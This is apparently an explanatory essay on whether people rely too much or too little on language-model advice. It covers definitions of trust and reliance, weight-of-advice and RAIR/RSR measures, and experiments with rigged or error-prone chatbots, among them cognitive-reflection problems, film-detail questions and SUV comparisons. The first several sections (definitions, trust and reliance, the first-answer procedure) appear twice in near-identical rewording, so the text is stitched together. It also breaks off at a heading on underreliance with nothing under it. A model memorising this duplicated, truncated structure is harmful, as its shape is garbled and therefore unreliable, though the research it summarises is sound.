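# Do people rely too much or too little on advice from language models?

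## What counts as relying too much or too little

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. People ask them about symptoms, contracts, exam problems, computer code and their private lives. The models tend to answer in the same fluent, assured prose whether they are right or wrong, and the person asking has to decide how much of the answer to use.

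Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people use advice from language models, and they disagree about whether people rely on it too much or too little. In some experiments people accept wrong answers from a chatbot, while in others they discount or ignore good advice, particularly when told it came from an AI. A third view is that people's general readiness to follow advice matters less than their ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Some of this disagreement is about how people behave, but a good deal of it comes from what researchers count as "too much" or "too little".

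This disagreement predates chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human forecaster even though the model was as good or better. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarizes their finding as people forgiving an algorithm's errors less readily than human ones. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same numerical advice more weight when the experimenters attributed it to an algorithm than when they attributed it to a person. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) lists several later studies that found neither. The advisers in the 2015 and 2019 papers gave only forecasts and estimates, without conversation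 or arguments. Both papers also compare an algorithm with a human adviser, which does not show whether people gave either one the weight its accuracy deserved, since someone can prefer the algorithm and still listen too little to both.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable an adviser is. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), for instance, participants rated four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI," on a seven-point scale. Reliance is whether a person adopts all, part or none of the advice.

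Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. The same customer may trust an adviser in general but overrule one particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also affect what people do. In one data set, from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was only 0.425.

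Overreliance means following wrong advice or giving an adviser more weight than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice or giving an adviser too little weight. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust and undertrust. Calibration is how closely people's trust or reliance matches an adviser's accuracy. A survey in which most people call chatbots unreliable does not contradict an experiment in which most people copy a chatbot's mistakes, because the survey measures trust and the experiment measures reliance.

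Both definitions join two standards with an "or", and much of the dispute depends on which standard is used. Advice can be judged wrong from a single answer, but whether a person gave an adviser too much weight depends on their policy over many answers, and a sensible policy will sometimes lead them to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, and *Expandable Abstracts* (Fok, 2023) also sets them out in a diagram. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever of the two, themselves or the adviser, they could expect to do better.

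### First answer, advice, final answer

In most experiments in this field, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge, and they used it with human advisers long before they used it with machines.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment on advice from a language model. In it, 400 online workers in the United States answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the contents of two photographed jars (403 chickpeas in one, 856 jellybeans in the other). After each first answer, the worker saw advice generated beforehand with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then answered again. Both answers could earn a bonus. The researchers showed right and wrong LSAT advice equally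 often, so the 50 per cent error rate in that advice does not measure how often GPT-4o itself fails on such questions.

Participants give a first answer before seeing the advice so that researchers can tell whether the advice influenced them. A participant who sees the question and the advice together and agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 collected a first answer.

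Asking participants to answer before they see advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have just committed to one may cling to it, which would make participants look more stubborn than they are in their own work. Bo and colleagues worry that paid participants who see the question and advice together have little reason to think at all, and will look more gullible than people who care about the result. Both worries seem sound to me as descriptions of laboratory studies, and together they mean that the choice of procedure can by itself push a study's results towards one side of the dispute.

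## What counts as relying too much or too little

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. People ask these chatbots about symptoms, contracts, exam problems, computer code and their private lives. The chatbots tend to answer in the same fluent, confident prose whether they are right or wrong. The person asking has to decide how much of the answer to use.

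Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people decide whether to follow a language model's advice, and they disagree about which way people err. Some experiments find that people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. Others find that people discount or ignore good advice, particularly when they are told it came from an AI. On a third view, people's general readiness to follow advice matters less than their ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Some of this disagreement is about how people behave, but a good deal of it comes from what researchers count as "too much" or "too little".

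The disagreement predates chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion: people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when the model was better. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarizes the finding as people forgiving an algorithm's errors less readily than human ones. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation: people gave numerical advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a person. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, list several later studies that found neither. The algorithms in the 2015 and 2019 studies gave forecasts and estimates but did not converse or offer arguments. Both papers also compare an algorithm with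 a human adviser, which leaves open whether people gave either one the weight its accuracy deserved, since someone can prefer the algorithm and still give both too little weight.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable an adviser is. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a seven-point scale and four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI." Reliance is what a person does with advice: adopt it, adopt part of it, or reject it.

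People don't always rely on advisers they trust, and they sometimes rely on ones they distrust. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A customer may also trust an adviser in general but overrule a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also affect what people do. In one data set from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was only 0.425.

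Overreliance means following wrong advice, or giving an adviser more weight than its accuracy warrants. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, or giving an adviser less weight than its accuracy warrants. Overtrust and undertrust are the corresponding attitudes. Calibration is how closely people's trust in an adviser, or their reliance on it, matches its accuracy. A survey in which most people call chatbots unreliable does not contradict an experiment in which most people copy a chatbot's mistakes, because the survey measured trust and the experiment measured reliance.

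Much of the dispute depends on the "or" in both definitions. One answer is enough to judge whether advice was wrong, but judging whether a person gave an adviser too much weight requires looking at their policy over many answers. A sensible policy will sometimes lead a person to follow wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded, and *Expandable Abstracts* (Fok, 2023) also sets them out in a diagram. By the outcome-graded standard, a person relies appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. By the strategy-graded standard, they rely appropriately if they follow whoever they could expect to do better, themselves or the adviser.

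### First answer, advice, final answer

In most experiments in this field, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge, and they used it with human advisors long before they used it with machines.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested how people use advice from a language model. They gave 400 online workers in the United States two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). After each first answer, the workers saw advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then answered again. Both answers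 could earn a bonus. The researchers showed right and wrong LSAT advice equally often, so its 50 per cent error rate does not reflect how often GPT-4o itself fails on such questions.

Researchers usually ask participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. Otherwise, when a participant agrees with the AI, researchers can't tell whether the advice persuaded them or they would have given that answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected a first answer.

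However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have just committed themselves to one may cling to it. Asking for a first answer would then make participants look more resistant to advice than they are in their ordinary work. Bo and colleagues worry that participants who see the question and the advice together have less incentive to engage with the task, and may look more gullible than people who care about the result. If both are right, the choice of procedure alone can push a study towards finding too little reliance or too much.

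Real conversations with a chatbot fit the three steps only loosely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that researchers developed these measures for systems that output a single label. A chatbot's reply may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, or give arguments for both options, and the user may ask five follow-up questions before deciding. Someone who accepts the chatbot's reasoning but rejects its recommendation has in some sense relied on it, but counting changed answers would not detect this.

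### Numerical estimates: the weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers measure reliance by how far the person moves. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, sees an AI's estimate of 200, and changes their guess to 130. They moved 30% of the way to the AI's estimate, so they gave its advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's estimate.

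Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how good each party is. Suppose that neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Call the variance of the person's errors (the average squared error) V₁ and the variance of the adviser's errors V₂. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w then has an error variance of (1 − w)²V₁ + w²V₂, which is smallest at

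best weight = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

When a person and an adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. An adviser whose typical error is half the person's has a quarter of the variance, so the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the adviser's typical error is twice the person's, the best weight is 0.2. Someone who gives both of these advisers a weight of 0.3 relies too little on the more accurate adviser and too much on the less accurate one.

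Relying too much and relying too little can reduce accuracy by different amounts. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 20 beans and an adviser's by 10. If the person gives the advice the best weight, 0.8, the final estimate is typically off by about 9. Adopting the advice outright, which is strictly overreliance, raises the error to 10, while giving it a weight of only 0.3 raises the error to more than 14. Krügel and colleagues report, from earlier work on advice in general, that people stick too closely to their own first estimates. With a good adviser, this adds more error than relying too much.

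The formula assumes that the person's and the adviser's errors are uncorrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the person's own guess adds less, and the best weight on a more accurate adviser rises. It reaches 1 when the adviser's typical error is half the person's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The second assumption often fails too. In the jar task of Bo and colleagues, first guesses averaged 20 per cent below the true count.

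Averages can also be misleading. The weights in that task clustered near 0 and near 1, so a mean in the middle would describe few participants. Bo and colleagues found that people relied on GPT-4o's figure in 79.7 per cent of cases if any movement towards it counted as reliance, but in 32.7 per cent if reliance meant adopting it almost completely. The weights can also be extreme when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such values.

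### Right-or-wrong questions: RAIR and RSR

For questions with a correct answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures. Among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100 per cent on both.

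In an invented example, a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right on her own. Her AI adviser gets 80 right.

| Before the advice takes effect | Questions | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the AI are both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| She is wrong, the AI is right | 30 | Switches on 18 | 18 |
| She is right, the AI is wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on 5 | 5 |
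| She and the AI are both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her RAIR is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, and her RSR is 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. She finishes with 73 right answers, more than she got alone but fewer than the AI got. She would have had 90 if she had chosen correctly at every disagreement.

She relies both too much and too little on advice in the same sitting. She gave up 5 right answers by accepting wrong advice and missed 12 more by rejecting right advice. A researcher studying overreliance could accurately report that she abandoned half of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, while one studying underreliance could accurately report that she rejected 40 per cent of its valid corrections. The first report sounds worse, but she lost less than half as many points by accepting wrong advice as by rejecting right advice.

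Other common measures give quite different numbers for the same 100 answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 83 per cent here, because she and the AI agreed on 60 questions from the start. The switch fraction covers only the 40 disagreements, and she switched on 23 of those, or 57.5 per cent. A study that didn't record first answers would count her as accepting wrong advice on 15 of 20 occasions, or 75 per cent, although she had reached the wrong answer unaided on 10 of those 15. Raees and Papangelis call this older way of counting the traditional view. About half of the studies in their review use it and about half use RAIR and RSR, so overreliance rates from different papers often cannot be compared.

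Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. An LSAT question has five options, so the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of RSR, but Bo and colleagues include them and count a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance.

The LSAT results of Bo and colleagues follow the same pattern as the invented ones. Participants got 36 per cent of the questions right at first and 46.1 per cent after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They would have scored about 50 per cent if they had always copied GPT-4o, and 62.1 per cent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their first answer or GPT-4o's was correct.

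### What each kind of error costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the literature. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little. Yet the researchers who ran such experiments often attribute most of the shortfall to people accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people follow the AI too much.

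Reliance can be judged by looking at the questions where the person and the AI disagree. When they agree, following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same answer. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so whether the person should follow the advice depends on how often it is the AI. For example, two people might use the same AI, which is right on 80 of 100 questions, and both follow 80 per cent of the advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong.

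| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 60 | 90 |
| Questions only the AI gets right | 30 | 5 |
| Questions only the person gets right | 10 | 15 |
| Right after following 80% of contrary advice | 76 | 82 |
| Right if the person always followed the AI | 80 | 80 |

The novice gains 24 correct answers and loses 8, while the expert gains 4 and loses 12. Both respond in the same way to the same AI, but this helps the novice and harms the expert because the AI is right in three quarters of its disagreements with the novice and only a quarter of those with the expert. Knowing the AI's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether someone relies on it too much.

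Judged by strategy, the novice can follow wrong advice 80 per cent of the time and still rely on the AI too little, although a study that reported only that figure would suggest overtrust. If the novice can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, the best policy is always to follow it. This would raise the novice's score from 76 to 80, even though the novice would then follow wrong advice 100 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues likewise accept that when nobody can detect the errors, a person should always follow the better performer.

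Guo and colleagues turn this into a definition. A person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and the right level is the one that an ideally rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. For the novice that level runs from 100 per cent, if the questions offer no clue to when the AI fails, down to 75 per cent, if the clues are perfect. At 80 per cent the novice may be on either side of the line. To place them, a researcher needs to know how often they follow right advice as well, what they could have noticed, and how often the AI wins the disagreements. (Signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise, offers another way to separate a general readiness to say yes from the ability to tell cases apart.)

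The mix of questions matters for the same reason. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of text classifier. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. Among people who saw the advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6 per cent and RSR 71.9 per cent. This means they switched in about 30 per cent of cases when the advice would have corrected them and about 28 per cent when it would have misled them. The researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could spot wrong advice, but switching at random would have given similar results. They also read the low RAIR as severe underreliance, which is not clear-cut because participants were right on 55.5 per cent of these reviews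 before any advice, slightly more often than the classifier. With the classifier's ordinary error rate, the same reluctance would have led to many avoidable mistakes.

All these calculations treat every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. A novice who always follows the AI gains 30 correct answers and loses 10, so doing this helps overall only if being misled is less than three times as harmful as missing a correction. Being misled may be much more harmful than that when it leads a doctor to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis.

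Guo and colleagues applied their definition to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected overreliance, and the new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This excess lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

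## The case that people rely too much

Researchers who think people rely too much on chatbots argue that people accept a fluent answer instead of working out their own, fail to notice when the chatbot is wrong, and end up more confident than they would have been without it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe "cognitive surrender," in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as their own judgment. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it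 as influential in today's decisions as the other two.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people usually give too little weight to advice from other people, only about a third. They argue that people instead give too much weight to AI advice, and that it also makes them less willing to admit that they don't know something.

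### Trick problems with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, but a little thought gives the right one. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

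In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification for each. About half of its answers were wrong, and participants didn't know this.

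People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chat. When people consulted the assistant, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer followed it in 73.2 per cent of cases. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent, and in the rest they rejected it but still answered wrongly.

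The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the assistant changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't record people's answers before they saw the assistant's, so we can't tell how many gave up a right answer because of it.

The comparison with people working alone allows a rough correction. If the chat window made no difference when people left it closed, the whole fall of 14 points came from the 53 per cent of problems on which they opened it and got a wrong answer. That is a fall of about 27 points on those problems. Participants would have got about 46 per cent of them right alone but got about 19 per cent right after the wrong advice, so they lost roughly six in ten of their right answers, which puts RSR at about 40 per cent. By the same reasoning,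 right advice corrected about 85 per cent of the answers they would have got wrong, which is an estimate of RAIR. On these estimates, participants were very ready to take both right and wrong advice.

Losing six in ten right answers is a lot for problems whose answers anyone can check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.10, they come to $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem. Yet most participants who opened the chat didn't catch the assistant's mistakes.

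The assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of this increase was justified, since the average score rose too, but only from about 46 to about 51 per cent. Confidence didn't fall significantly among participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant. In the third experiment Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after every problem and found it about equally high whether the assistant was right or wrong. Still, the answers people felt surer of were more often correct.

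#### Who resisted

In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat with the assistant once or never, and their scores depended little on whether it would have given them a right or a wrong answer. Among those who opened it at least twice and had no time limit, accuracy was 80.0 per cent when the assistant was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. The frequent users did about as well as the others on a short intelligence test, but they trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less.

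Among people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, those with higher intelligence scores and those who liked effortful thinking were more likely to reject it and answer correctly. Trust in AI had the largest association, with the odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it about four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the problems, so some participants may have reported more trust because they thought the assistant had done well. The intelligence result is less consistent than the trust result, since intelligence didn't predict who followed the advice when the second experiment was analyzed alone.

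The gap between right and wrong advice persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid and given feedback, although this made them reject more of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people adopted wrong answers and felt confident about them. It is less clear that people "surrendered" in Shaw and Nave's sense. They counted it as surrender whenever a participant consulted a wrong answer and followed it, which would include participants who read the justification carefully and found it convincing, or who had already made the same mistake. They also didn't vary how fluent or humanlike the answers were, so the idea that fluent prose caused these effects is still a hypothesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about humanlike cues.

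### Giving up "I don't know"

Every participant in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to give an answer. Marcoccia and her colleagues studied what happens when people can decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

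In the first experiment people could put each question to the live model. In the next three they could ask for advice and see one of three answers that the model had given earlier. The share of questions on which people said they didn't know, or left the answer blank, fell in every experiment:

| Experiment (no payment for accuracy) | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
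| 1a: live model, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b | 32% | 2% |
| 4: recorded answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The fall from 44 to 3 per cent is the largest of the five. The starting point in the second experiment may be low because of the confidence ratings, which Marcoccia and colleagues suspect encouraged people to guess. In the last experiment, people saw advice they hadn't asked for, as they do when a search engine puts an AI summary above the results. They stopped answering "I don't know" just as readily.

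The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the unpaid conditions of the last three experiments, 27.5 per cent of responses were correct without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In experiment 3, people answered about 40 per cent of the questions wrongly without AI and about 88 per cent with it. If people had used the advice only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the number of right answers could not have fallen. It fell by about two thirds, so the advice must also have replaced right answers that people would have given alone.

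The unpaid participants with AI may have copied nearly every answer. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) was right by the researchers' answer key, and another (a team in white shirts with blue trim) was arguably right. A participant who copied every answer would have scored 6 to 11 per cent, and the three unpaid groups with AI scored between 7 and 11 per cent. In experiment 2, the unpaid participants asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the 6 questions.

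The confidence figures also come from that experiment. Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28 per cent right, so they had a fair idea of how little they knew. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10 per cent right. Small payments for right answers, with equal penalties for wrong ones, helped only somewhat.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. They acknowledge that their data fit other explanations too. People may have trusted the AI, or felt that a wrong answer would have milder consequences for them once they had an answer ready.

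### Errors that the model made by itself

In both of these studies the researchers arranged for the advice to be bad. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use. In the spring of 2023, 90 online workers chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine. The others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, which replied in sentences but treated each query separately and gave no sources.

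The researchers didn't alter the model's answers, but they chose the last of the five tasks because the model tended to fail on it. The model often mixed up the Toyota 4Runner's seats-up and seats-down cargo space, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

People using the language model and people using ordinary search were about equally accurate on the first four tasks (95 and 92 per cent). Over all the tasks, those with the model took about half as long, an estimated 1.6 minutes per task against 3.4. On the last task, those with the model were 47 per cent accurate, against 93 per cent for those with ordinary search.

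People's queries explain the result. Of the 51 people using the tool, 27 got wrong information on the last task and chose the wrong car. Of these, 23 were among the 30 people who made only one query, and most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. The other four made two queries. The remaining 24 people got correct information, often by asking for the measurements in smaller pieces, and all of them chose correctly. The group was small, but everyone in it who got a wrong answer followed it, without rephrasing the question or asking again about one of the cars. The people using the tool rated its reliability as highly as the other group rated the search engine's, and they enjoyed using it more.

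A second experiment shows that people could catch such errors when highlighting prompted them to look. Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 workers a tool built on GPT-3, an earlier model, and supplied it with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third and last task. For two of the three groups, they highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50 per cent or less as it wrote. On the last task, 26 per cent of workers chose correctly without highlighting, 53 per cent with red highlighting alone, and 58 per cent when the other measurements were also highlighted in green.

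People with the highlighting did better mainly because they made follow-up queries. Among those who began the last task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up query. In the group without it, 19 people began both the second and third tasks the same way, and only 2 followed up on either. The highlighting helps only when the model has low confidence in a wrong answer, as it did with the 4Runner. It would leave a high-confidence error unmarked or mark it in green.

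In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers for all three tasks. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task description, paste in whole sections and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some had doubts and asked it a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. People who let fewer errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

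The setting encouraged copying, though. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot, and chose time limits and task difficulty so that participants would need it. Their records are therefore better evidence of what careless use looks like than of how common it is.

### Is it sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right?

Most people's experience with chatbots comes from outside the laboratory, where the answers are usually good, so learning to accept them is reasonable. If an experimenter then secretly makes half or nearly all of the answers wrong, people will accept many errors, but this doesn't show that their habit is bad. By the standard that grades people's strategy, they rely too much only if they could have expected to do better by following the assistant less.

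The researchers themselves accept that relying on AI can be rational. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best course when the system is better than the person. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, and that this makes reliance hard to study.

The objection looks different for each study, because both the share of bad advice and its overall effect on accuracy vary so much:

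| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Right without the model | Right with it, over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | 46% | About 51% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid | Nearly all | 28% | 9% |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Mostly confined to one task in five | About 92% | About 86% |

Shaw and Nave's design does not answer the objection, and their results partly support it. Their participants did better with an assistant that was wrong half of the time than alone. If they had used and followed an assistant in the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have gained from any that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With one that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have scored about 67 per cent, compared with 46 per cent alone. Checking the answers would have raised their scores further,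 but if the only choice was between using the assistant and doing without it, using it was sensible.

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool by making the advice almost always wrong. The adviser was indeed unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. They saw only an unnamed AI, and had good reason to expect something like the chatbots they already knew.

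Those chatbots would have done much better. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to three leading models and published the replies. By the study's answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. That is 13 out of 18, or 72 per cent, on questions chosen to make language models fail. The rate on ordinary questions is presumably higher. Participants reported confidence of 76 out of 100, which would have been about right if they had been using one of these models. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. Even if they do, they would often be better off, because they would be giving a right answer where they would otherwise have given none.

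Spatharioti and colleagues come closest to answering the objection. The model made the error itself, and the same tool did well on the other tasks. But they chose the hard task and put it last, after four tasks on which trusting the tool had worked. The experiment shows how people respond to such an error, but not how often they encounter one. If one comparison in twenty were as hard for the model as the one involving the 4Runner, its users would lose about two percentage points of accuracy and save half their time. Many car shoppers would accept that trade-off, but few people would accept it from a tool that checks drug doses.

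The planted errors of Liu and colleagues appeared in every task, so their study doesn't help here.

#### What the objection leaves standing

An adviser's good record justifies trust only on questions like those it has answered well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes how people generalize too widely from success at one task. A person who can explain a contract can usually also read a timetable, because both use the same abilities, and people tend to assume that a model's abilities are linked in the same way. The paper gives the example of someone who turns to a companion chatbot during a mental health crisis. The film questions are somewhat similar, since a model that does well on a film's plot may have very little information about what is on the screen. Participants might have suspected this, although the leading models' replies suggest that the suspicion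 would now often be wrong.

The objection is also weaker where checking is easy. Following a good adviser without checking makes sense when checking takes more effort than it is likely to save. One more query would have exposed the error about the 4Runner, and one addition is enough to check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented, and they could have looked the cases up. Ibrahim and colleagues use this incident to argue that skilled professionals also accept plausible errors when they are short of time. A single incident can't establish how common such errors are, but it shows that skipping checks, though sensible for minor questions, can be a bad habit in court.

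Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who leave their thinking to a model may lose the skill and motivation to do it themselves, and with them the ability to tell when the model is wrong. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who had worked with AI did worse without it. That AI analyzed images, so the research is only indirect evidence about chatbots. If the same happens with language models, a person could be right to follow the advice on each occasion and still be worse off after some years.

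Because of such risks, Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to measure overreliance routinely. They answer the objection that there is little evidence of a widespread problem by arguing that researchers lack suitable ways to measure it and shouldn't wait for harm to become common before acting. That is a good reason to collect evidence, but it doesn't show that people rely too much. Their proposed measure also has a drawback, because it would count as overreliance any case where someone relies on a model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. A patient who sensibly follows good advice but has bad luck would count as relying too much.

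They also argue that the problem won't fade as models improve, because the remaining errors will be more convincing and so harder to detect. Each remaining error may well be harder to detect, but people won't necessarily accept more errors in total. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and its users accept 80 per cent of the wrong answers, or 16 errors. If a better model is wrong on only 2 in 100 and its users accept both wrong answers, they accept 2 errors. The harm could still grow if people ask better models about more serious matters and check the answers less.

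## The case that people rely too little

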